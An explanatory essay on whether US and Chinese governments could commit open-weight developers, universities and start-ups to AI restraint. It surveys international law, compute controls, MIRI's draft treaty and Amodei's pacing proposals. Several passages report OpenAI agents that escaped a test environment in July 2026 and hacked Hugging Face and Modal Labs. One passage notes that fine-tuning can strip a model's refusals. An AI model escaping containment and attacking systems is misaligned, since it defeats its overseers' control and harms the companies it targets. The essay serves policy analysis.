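# Can governments promise AI restraint on behalf of open-weight developers, universities and start-ups?

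## What a promise of restraint is, and which developers it would have to cover

A commitment of restraint on artificial intelligence (AI) is a state's promise that developers under its jurisdiction will not train, release or deploy certain systems, or will do so only under set conditions. As of early December 2026, the United States and China, where most of the strongest models come from, had begun to talk about AI risks but had made no such promise to each other. Any mutual limit would depend on each government's ability to make its own developers comply. That is fairly easy to imagine for a handful of large firms, but harder for a company that publishes its models for anyone to download, a university group, or a programmer who alters somebody else's model at home.

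### Weights, training and computing power

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines without asking the developer. The American company Anthropic sells access to its Claude models but keeps their weights private. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, posts its models' weights on the internet, so its models are called open-weight. The term refers only to the weights, and many developers who release them keep their training data and code secret.

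Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, to teach it a skill or stop it from refusing certain requests. It costs a tiny fraction of what the original training cost, and the result is a derivative model. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. It requires a large number of the other model's answers, but not its weights.

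Training is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. As a rule of thumb, a training run takes 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Apertus, a model that two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N then counts only those. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Both totals are below 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, the thresholds that lawmakers have mostly chosen.

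### What a state could promise

The simplest promise to write down is a ceiling on training computation, under which no developer may train a model with more than, say, 10^26 FLOP. A government can check compliance before a dangerous model exists, because a run of that size occupies a large data centre for weeks or months. But a ceiling on single runs does little about fine-tuning and distillation, which use much less computation than training from scratch. A fixed ceiling also allows more capable models each year as training methods improve.

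A government could instead promise that models will be tested before release. Developers could train what they like but would have to submit each model to an examiner before releasing it, so the state would need people who can run the tests and an official with the power to block a release. A failed test after launch is still useful when a company sells access, because the company can withdraw the model, but an open-weight developer cannot recall copies that other people have already downloaded.

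A pause would stop developers from training new systems for a set time. If it applied only above a certain level of capability, developers below that level would keep training and start to catch up with the leaders. If it had no such threshold, it would cover every university laboratory with a rack of chips.

The last candidate is a promise that nobody will publish the weights of a model above a set capability threshold, such as being able to break into well-defended computer networks unaided. This would hardly affect Anthropic, but it would constrain open-weight developers, the strongest of which are Chinese. For that reason, an American negotiator might like it and a Chinese one might refuse it. Beijing has shown some interest in controlling what leaves the country, though. In October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on advanced AI technology.

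A treaty could word all four either as a promise of a result ("No developer will train such a model") or as a promise of effort ("Each party will take all measures available to it to prevent such training"). Under the first, stricter wording, a government breaks its promise as soon as one start-up trains such a model, however hard the government tried to prevent it.

### How a state answers for private conduct

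International law does not hold a state responsible for everything its citizens and companies do. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules in 2001 in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. States never made the text a treaty, but courts widely rely on it.

Under Article 4, the conduct of a state organ is the conduct of the state, so when a ministry or an army trains a model, the state is training it. Article 5 extends this to outside bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when they act in that capacity. The Commission's commentary gives the example of private security firms that guard prisons. A company that trains a chatbot for sale is not exercising that kind of authority. Article 8 covers private persons who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or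 control.

Courts have read Article 8 narrowly, so it may not cover a Chinese company just because the company has a Communist Party committee inside it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered abuses by the contras, rebels in Nicaragua whom the United States had financed, trained and equipped. It held that the United States was not responsible, because nobody had shown that it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. State ownership alone does not make a state responsible for a company's conduct either, according to the Commission's commentary. The United States would therefore have to show that the Chinese government had directed the particular training run or release it was complaining about, and would rarely have the evidence. China would face the same difficulty over a release by Meta.

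So a promise about private developers has to create its own duty, and the obvious model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. It also had to cover private firms, which own much of the chemical industry. Article VII requires each member state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids the state to do, and to pass criminal laws to that effect. Those laws must also cover the state's nationals abroad. Each state designates a national authority as the point of contact and tells the treaty organisation in The Hague what measures it has taken. A state that never passes these laws breaches the treaty even if nobody under its rule ever makes a weapon.

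Domestic courts then help decide how far the promise reaches. American prosecutors used the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had spread irritant chemicals on the door handle and mailbox of her husband's lover. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction in 2014 because Congress had not clearly meant the statute to cover such local crimes. Other governments did not mind that ruling, but they would mind one that exempted open-weight developers from an AI statute.

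Where no treaty applies, a state still owes other states due diligence. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid them, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because its authorities must have known about the minefield and gave no warning. In 2010, in a dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the Court held that diligence requires a state to supervise private operators as well as pass rules. In 2007 it had held that a state must make every reasonable effort to prevent genocide but need not succeed, and that how much it must do depends on its capacity to influence the people concerned.

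If this last point applies to AI, a government with tight control over its developers owes more than one whose constitution limits its control, and two states that sign the same text may end up with unequal duties. Due diligence also depends on what a government knew or should have known. If someone in Ohio modifies a downloaded model and uses it against a hospital in Wuhan, the American government may well have known nothing about it.

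### The developers

Six Chinese companies stand out among open-weight developers: DeepSeek; Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group behind the Qwen models; Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi; Z.ai, which grew out of Tsinghua University and makes GLM; MiniMax; and Xiaomi, better known for phones. In September 2026 Xiaomi claimed the lead for its new MiMo-V2.6-Pro, with 46.3 points on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 45 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and 44 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, 2026). VentureBeat put DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at 39 that month. The order of the top three is unreliable, because their scores are close and the ranking is Xiaomi's own. But several Chinese companies are close to the top of the open field, so Beijing could not keep a promise of restraint by putting pressure on only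 one of them.

Some American open models come from companies that also sell closed ones. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* lists current open models including Meta's Muse Glimmer, the chip company Nvidia's Nemotron models, and Beam, from the start-up Reflection AI. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released two open-weight models under the name gpt-oss in August 2025 but keeps its flagship model closed. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, goes further than any of these companies by also publishing the training data and code for its Olmo models.

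Other developers answer to neither Washington nor Beijing. They include Mistral in Paris, which published the weights of its Mistral Large 3 in December 2025; the Technology Innovation Institute, a state body in Abu Dhabi that makes the Falcon models; and the Swiss universities behind Apertus. China also has state-backed institutes, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which makes the Intern models, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Some of these bodies might count as organs of their states under the 2001 Articles, which would make it easier for a government to answer for them than for any private company.

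A promise would also have to cover small start-ups and people who start from weights that somebody else has released. The two groups overlap. Prime Intellect, a start-up in San Francisco, built its INTELLECT-3 model of November 2025 on a base model from Z.ai. The Straits Times reports that Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 on a version of Kimi. Both products began with a training run in China, beyond the reach of an American promise, and were then trained further by an American company, beyond the reach of a Chinese one. A treaty that defined a developer as whoever carried out the original training would not cover this further training. People who modify released weights are also the hardest group to count, since fine-tuning a small model takes little more than the file and a rented graphics chip.

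The Straits Times reports that Chinese models took the top three places by tokens processed in October 2026 on OpenRouter, an online marketplace through which programmers send requests to many companies' models. Among the American customers it names, Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Qwen, the delivery company DoorDash routes some internal tasks through Kimi, and a US government website used an Alibaba model to let people search proposed federal regulations. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and its customers can switch to a cheaper model in minutes, so its ranking probably overstates how widely low-priced models are used. But the ranking also omits every copy that runs on a company's own machines, and a government would find those copies the hardest to trace.

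### What governments and companies have agreed so far

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed on two measures. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes them as a dialogue "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits", with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House version differs mainly in vocabulary, calling the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" after President Trump's preferred name for the technology. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

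Economic officials have run much of the US-China dialogue on AI. A first AI session took place before the summit, during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed the incident channel that month, but it was still not operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters.

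Even a hotline between governments would depend on private developers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention similarly requires governments to apply the treaty's prohibitions to private parties through domestic law. Such reporting would work best for companies that run their own models, because a developer like DeepSeek cannot see what a stranger does with a downloaded copy.

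Bessent set out American hopes for the next round in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November. The Treasury released the text the same day (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to keep human judgment in command of the technology, and warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Of the four kinds of promise, the proposed exchange is closest to testing before release, but the two governments could share practices without requiring any company to test its models.

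Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further detail on what the guardrails would be, when negotiations would start or how they would apply. Bessent said the presidents agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If that holds, it is the most definite result of the autumn, but it does not concern private developers, because armies are state organs and each government already answers for its own.

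There is also some doubt about how firmly the Chinese side holds it. According to Xinhua's account, as relayed by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, which is much vaguer. *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026), from the Chinese politics newsletter Sinocism, found little new in the Chinese readout beyond a plan to draw up an "action plan" for the overall relationship. Washington had not yet issued a readout at that point.

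Neither government seems close to going further. Trump rejected global AI regulation on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

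No developer or third country is a party to any of this, so Mistral and the Swiss and Emirati institutes have not joined it, either directly or through their governments. A separate declaration of November 2026 includes the United States, the Emirates and eight other countries, but not France or Switzerland. VOA describes it as a pact to protect AI supply chains and stop the theft and smuggling of the technology, with no limits on what its signatories build.

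The nearest thing to a promise by developers themselves is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). None of these limits what a company may train or publish. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump has called it "morally binding".

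Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, which all release open weights, signed the accord, so it nominally covers some American open-weight developers. Microsoft, Amazon, Reflection AI and Ai2 did not sign, nor did any university or Chinese company. Anysphere and Prime Intellect, whose models are built on Chinese weights, did not sign either.

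## The views that neither government can make the promise, or that only Beijing can

The accord's six signatories are only a few of those a treaty would have to cover. Some writers conclude that no government can make promises for the rest. Others think China's government could, because its leaders can stop a company without a statute or a court order. Both groups doubt that the US government could, so their disagreement is about China.

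### Many developers, and no way to recall a release

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the sceptical case in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue against what they call nonproliferation, meaning any policy that limits how many people can obtain powerful AI. Licences for developers, export controls on chips and bans on open-weight models all count. They were not writing about a treaty between the United States and China, but a mutual promise of restraint would be a policy of this kind. With a point added from a later essay of theirs, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their argument applies to such a promise as follows:

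1. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and many share their code, data and training methods.
2. The cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling, so more developers can reach it each year.
3. Once a developer has published weights, no government can recall the copies.
4. AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, so a government has no single point at which it can stop developers.
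5. A government can honestly promise only what it can enforce at a price it is willing to pay.
6. So neither government can promise restraint on behalf of these developers, and both should prepare for dangerous capabilities to spread.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, support the points about cost and irreversibility but do not draw the same conclusion. Greater compute efficiency lowers the price of a given capability, which they call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But greater efficiency also raises what the biggest spenders can achieve (the performance effect), so dangerous capabilities should usually appear first in the models of a few large companies. Governments that oversee those companies can therefore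 address the most severe risks, "at least for a time".

Publishing the weights shortens that time, because anyone who downloads them gets the capability without paying to train it. Publication can't be undone, but that alone does not defeat a promise. The two governments could ignore every model already online and promise only that nobody will publish a stronger one. But if a government missed even one such release, it could not reverse it, so much depends on how many developers are capable of making one.

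Suppose that each of 50 developers has a 98 per cent chance of respecting the limit, and that they decide independently. The chance that all 50 respect it is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. With six developers it is about 89 per cent. The inputs are invented, and real developers do not decide independently, since one order from Beijing might restrain several at once. But the example shows how quickly a promise of result becomes unsafe to make as the group grows. A promise of effort could survive one failure, so this argument is strongest against a promise of result.

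Whether a government can make the promise depends on how many developers could reach the restricted capability while the promise is in force, and whether they all need something that a government can withhold. Counting models can exaggerate the size of this group. Alibaba's Qwen models have 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, but most of these are presumably too weak for a treaty to cover.

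The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 4, the claim that AI has no bottleneck. Refuting it would require a case in which a government held back a model and nobody outside that government's control published an equal for a year or more because they could not get something they needed. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate for such a bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor regard export controls on chips as a modest and defensible measure, but they doubt that the controls keep dangerous capabilities out of reach. They argue that open-weight models and paid access leave the public at most a few months behind the strongest systems.

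They also worry about what enforcement would require. A government would have to restrict open-weight releases and perhaps even paid access to capable models, and it would have to tighten the rules as training became cheaper. As a precedent, they cite the American government's attempt to stop the spread of encryption software. It imposed export controls and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software, but court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid the restrictions. This shows that a democracy may give up on enforcement, but it is much weaker evidence about a government that does not have to worry about its courts.

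### Resilience as the alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. A resilient hospital can survive a cyberattack whether the attacker used Claude, a modified copy of Qwen or no AI at all, so its safety does not depend on anyone's promise of restraint.

For cybersecurity, they recommend paying people to report software flaws and using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, which cannot afford much protection. They point out that automated tools for finding flaws, which anyone can download, have outperformed unaided humans for years. Defenders adopted the tools too, and had the advantage of better access to their own systems. For biological weapons, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps in the controls. Even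 with a chatbot's help, an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

They sort resilience policies into four groups, and think that three of them would help whatever AI turns out to be:

- protecting democratic institutions such as a free press
- building up technical expertise in government
- direct defences, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers

The fourth group of measures includes promoting open-weight releases and spreading authority among several regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They still cautiously recommend the measures because they think such a system is unlikely and because concentrating AI in a few companies has its own dangers. For example, if thousands of applications rely on one model, a flaw in that model exposes all of them, much as worms once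 spread through the many computers that ran Microsoft Windows.

An incident in July 2026 supports part of this. When an autonomous AI attack hit Hugging Face, the safeguards on the leading closed models blocked the company's requests for help in analysing it, according to the Manhattan Institute. Hugging Face's staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model they could run on their own servers. But the attackers turned out to be OpenAI's agents. That casts doubt on the expectation that the leading companies will keep their systems under control, and Narayanan and Kapoor's wider outlook rests partly on the belief that people will stay in charge.

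The harder problem for resilience is that some capabilities may favour the attacker. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, a model that predicts how proteins behave might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. They think governments may then have to restrict the capability itself, even though full control may prove impossible. Resilience also needs money and competent administration. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the American federal government has a poor record here, and that telling a few companies what to do is politically easier than repairing thousands of hospitals and water systems.

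People can favour open release without thinking governments are powerless. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes giving American companies legal protection to cooperate on security in return for publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation, so the plan assumes that someone can hold a release back.

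Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, defended openness on safety grounds at the Paris AI summit in 2025. She said that open-source models carry risks but help people find and fix flaws quickly, and that she worried more about the complete opacity of some large companies' models (Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who took part in the same discussion, was more concerned about misuse.

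People can also want stronger defences without thinking AI is a normal technology. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's main thesis but accepts that their policy conclusions may be right. It argues that the West cannot safely slow the development of its defensive capabilities while its adversaries improve their offensive ones. Someone who reasons this way might oppose a promise of restraint even if both governments could keep it.

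### What a party-state can order

The other view, that only Beijing can make the promise, rests on the difference between the two political systems. *Is CCP authoritarianism good for building safe AI?*, also posted on LessWrong, argues that American companies can do something until the government bans it, while the Chinese rule is closer to "do it and we might shut your company down", though it also warns against trusting the Chinese Communist Party. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke makes a narrower claim in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, about the export controls that Beijing proposed in October 2026. She thinks Beijing is not shutting off its open models now but is making clear that it can.

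Hardly anyone seems to defend the whole argument in print. Put together from these pieces, it runs:

1. A government can answer for private developers if it can make them obey.
2. China's leaders can direct a company without first passing a statute or defending the order in court, and its managers know this.
3. American officials need legal authority for such an order, and a developer can challenge it in court, including on free-speech grounds.
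4. The Chinese developers that matter are few enough, and depend enough on official goodwill, for an order to reach them all.
5. So Beijing can promise restraint and Washington cannot.

The usual example of such an order is the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company that Jack Ma founded. Chinese regulators stopped it at the last minute in 2020, after Ma had publicly criticised the country's financial regulation. AI companies are already heavily supervised too. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls China's AI rules the most burdensome in the world over the past four years, and notes that they include extensive vetting of models before release. China largely caught up with the United States in the same period, so its companies can evidently obey burdensome rules and still compete. But a commitment of restraint might stop a company from building a stronger model next year, which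 a rule about chatbot output does not do.

The argument depends on premise 2, that companies do what the central government tells them, and there are reasons to doubt it. *AI Development Path* (2025), a study of the Chinese state's dealings with private AI companies, found that local governments steer them mainly with financial support rather than commands. Where the state owns shares, it usually lacks a controlling stake and leaves the board's powers alone. A company that cooperates in return for financial support may behave very differently when Beijing asks it to give up a product.

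Local officials may also protect a company that brings their city growth and prestige. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay that tests a proposed treaty against Chinese politics, compares this with the campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017. Officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. The comparison is also evidence that Beijing can enforce its rules, since it overcame local resistance once it cared enough. But while a factory can still clean up after two years of cheating, enforcement that late would not undo a developer's release of forbidden weights, because published weights cannot be taken back.

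The view that only Beijing can make the promise would be clearly refuted if Beijing ordered several developers to withhold a model and one of them published it anyway, or moved its team abroad and published it from there. Even if every Chinese company obeyed, an American statute that restricted releases and survived in court would show that a democracy can make the promise too.

Beijing may be able to make the promise but not want to. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, writes that Chinese policymakers worry more about political and social stability than about losing control of AI. Chinese companies are trying to catch up with American ones, so they have little reason to accept a slowdown. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, is more hopeful. According to DigiTimes, he told the Financial Times that many Chinese officials trained as engineers and understand the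 existential risks better than Western politicians do. Even if he is right, those officials may still decide that falling behind would be worse.

### Why a rival might not believe it

The first standard reply is that leaders who can privately order restraint can also privately lift it. Suppose a government would gain G by secretly letting a company resume training and would lose L if the other side found out, which has probability q. The government has a reason to keep its promise only while q × L is greater than G.

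In China q may be low. Chinese rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside an AI company during development, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but they answer to the same leadership that might want to cheat. Courts and technology companies influence American AI policy from outside the government, as a Lawfare article observes, while the Chinese state suppresses dissent. An American official who quietly dropped a restriction would be more likely than a Chinese official to face a lawsuit or a leak to the press.

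L could shrink as well. *Local detours on a narrow path* argues that China has more reason to comply while it needs foreign chips and markets, and will have less once it can make advanced chips at home. It cites North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, America's from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and Russia's from the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. All three governments announced that they were leaving, so the cases are better evidence that states abandon inconvenient treaties than that they cheat in secret. The United States withdrew even though it is a democracy with independent courts.

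How much this reply matters depends on the promise. Beijing could secretly let a company train a forbidden model, but other countries would notice if DeepSeek published one for anyone to download. Outside inspection could also raise q without changing China's political system. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects civil nuclear sites in China alongside Chinese regulators, and the same essay treats this as a useful precedent. It also suggests that strong central mandates and Party officials inside companies could help embed safety commitments, if the leadership wanted them.

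The other standard reply is that a law takes longer to make but gives a rival more reason to trust it. Douglass North and Barry Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) is the classic version of this argument. It argues that lenders trusted the Crown more after England's revolution of 1688 because Parliament and independent courts had made it harder for the king to break his word. An American statute on AI would have some of the same advantage. A president who wanted to drop it would have to persuade Congress to repeal it, and Beijing could follow the attempt in the news.

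But only statutes have that advantage, and a president can withdraw an executive order about as easily as Xi can change an instruction. Courts could also undo the promise, since a judge who can stop a president from ignoring a law can also strike it down. Beijing would have good reason to discount the statute until it had survived a developer's legal challenge.

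## The views that controlling computing power is enough, or that only the leading developers need be bound

A government that had to answer for every developer would need either the power to command them, as Beijing has, or a law that American courts would uphold. Some writers think governments could bind far fewer parties. One proposal would put the duty on owners of large numbers of AI chips, since anyone who trains a dangerous model has to buy or rent them. Another would bind only the few companies with the most capable models.

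### Chips as the bottleneck

Narayanan and Kapoor's case against nonproliferation depends on AI having no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), including several OpenAI researchers and Yoshua Bengio, argue that computing power comes close to being one. They divide the technical ingredients of an AI model into data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy data, an algorithm or a finished model, but somebody has to manufacture, ship and plug in each chip.

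Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make chips easier to govern. Chips are detectable in bulk, because training a leading model often takes thousands of them in a large data centre that uses a lot of power. They are excludable, so a government can stop a particular customer from getting them, which is much harder with an algorithm or a downloaded file. Computing power is also quantifiable. If a building holds 10,000 chips and each performs at most 10^15 useful operations a second, nobody can have used more than about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP there in the past month. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print their finest circuits.

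Controlling computing power is attractive for a treaty because it makes the number of developers matter much less. If 50 start-ups rent from six cloud companies, the government can require the six to report large training runs and refuse forbidden ones, without knowing in advance which start-up will cheat. Sastry and colleagues also discuss an international register of chips, limits on the connections between chips so that nobody can join too many together, and a system under which a risky run cannot start until several parties approve. They don't all endorse these ideas, and some of the technology still needs fundamental research. A government could introduce reporting long before it could rely on chips that enforce a treaty by themselves.

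They also admit that chip controls have limits. Some specialised models, such as military ones, may be dangerous without needing much computing power. Better training methods reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability, and the controls give companies a reason to smuggle chips or build a separate supply chain. Even so, they advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy. Their version would cover large training runs but not a hobbyist fine-tuning a downloaded model.

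### A treaty built on chip limits

Campaigners have been drafting treaties based on this idea for some years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft of a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The strictest detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a ban, possibly lasting decades, on building AI that is substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its governing council.

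The draft sorts new training runs by size:

| Training computation | Rule | Models of this size |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens (6 × 10^21) |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 7 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens (6.3 × 10^23) |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24), gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), Apertus (about 6.3 × 10^24) |

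Under the training limits that Scher and colleagues propose, DeepSeek could keep R1 online but could not train another model on that scale. Neither could the Swiss universities behind Apertus, although nobody suggests they are trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limits too high would be far worse than setting them too low.

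People could still train in secret, so the draft also prohibits anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does 10^15 useful operations a second, roughly half its peak speed at low precision, 16 would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. Someone could therefore break the lower limit quickly without using a monitored facility, but reaching 10^24 would take much longer.

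At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Governments would also have to find the chips that people already own, with the help of sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary registration would work, because the US and Chinese governments would each assume the other was hiding chips.

All of these limits would weaken if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. After two years, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.1 × 10^23, which the same 16 chips could perform in 80 days. After a little over four years, it would take 10^22 FLOP, and a developer could train it without asking anyone's permission. A single invention can also deliver around two years of that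 progress at once. The same researchers estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement roughly sevenfold by itself.

Scher and colleagues, who have worked out chip control in the most detail, do not believe it is enough. Their draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better training algorithms and research that would make monitoring harder, though it exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars. A university could breach the treaty through theoretical work alone, even if it owned no chips. Developers of medium-sized models would have to use approved methods. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant research skills, and propose monitoring them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering.

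Weights that developers have already released would stay in use. The draft aims to stop new training while letting people keep running current AI, and monitors would check whether a facility was training models or running them. Modifying the released weights would take far less computing than even the lower limit, since fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP.

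That is tolerable only while no available model can cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues accept this in their November 2025 draft, and say that once such a model exists, governments will have to control who runs models as well as who trains them, which would be more invasive. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test environment and also hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nobody could download those agents, and they did little damage, but the incident makes it harder to assume that current models are safe to leave running.

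A treaty between Washington and Beijing alone would not satisfy MIRI either. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only those two countries stopped, the next developer would catch up with them in a couple of years. They would press outsiders with export controls and sanctions and, if those failed, have coalition members disrupt the offending project. They concede that neither government is worried enough to sign such an agreement, and that the United States would give up its lead.

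### Binding only the leaders

The case for binding only the leading developers starts from the claim that the worst dangers lie in capabilities no model has yet. Pilz and colleagues expect such capabilities to appear first at the companies that spend the most. If those companies slow down, everyone else has more time to prepare, including the people who repair software and write laws. Axios quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying after the July hack that developers may have to slow down to allow "enough time for society to harden". Narayanan and Kapoor also want society to harden, but would not restrict developers to achieve this.

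Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has set out the best-known plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and he fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He does not want to stop training. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

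1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic has committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Leading companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

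Amodei thinks a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. He now believes that "even an extra year or two" of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei does not say whether he would want a pause that included every relevant party. A negotiator would also need to know this, because a treaty is supposed to remove the worry that the other side will carry on.

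Amodei is not a neutral party, since Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public (The Indian Express) and he expects the leading companies to lose no commercial advantage from coordinated pacing. But many employees at rival companies have also called for some way to slow down. Their statement "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, asks the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

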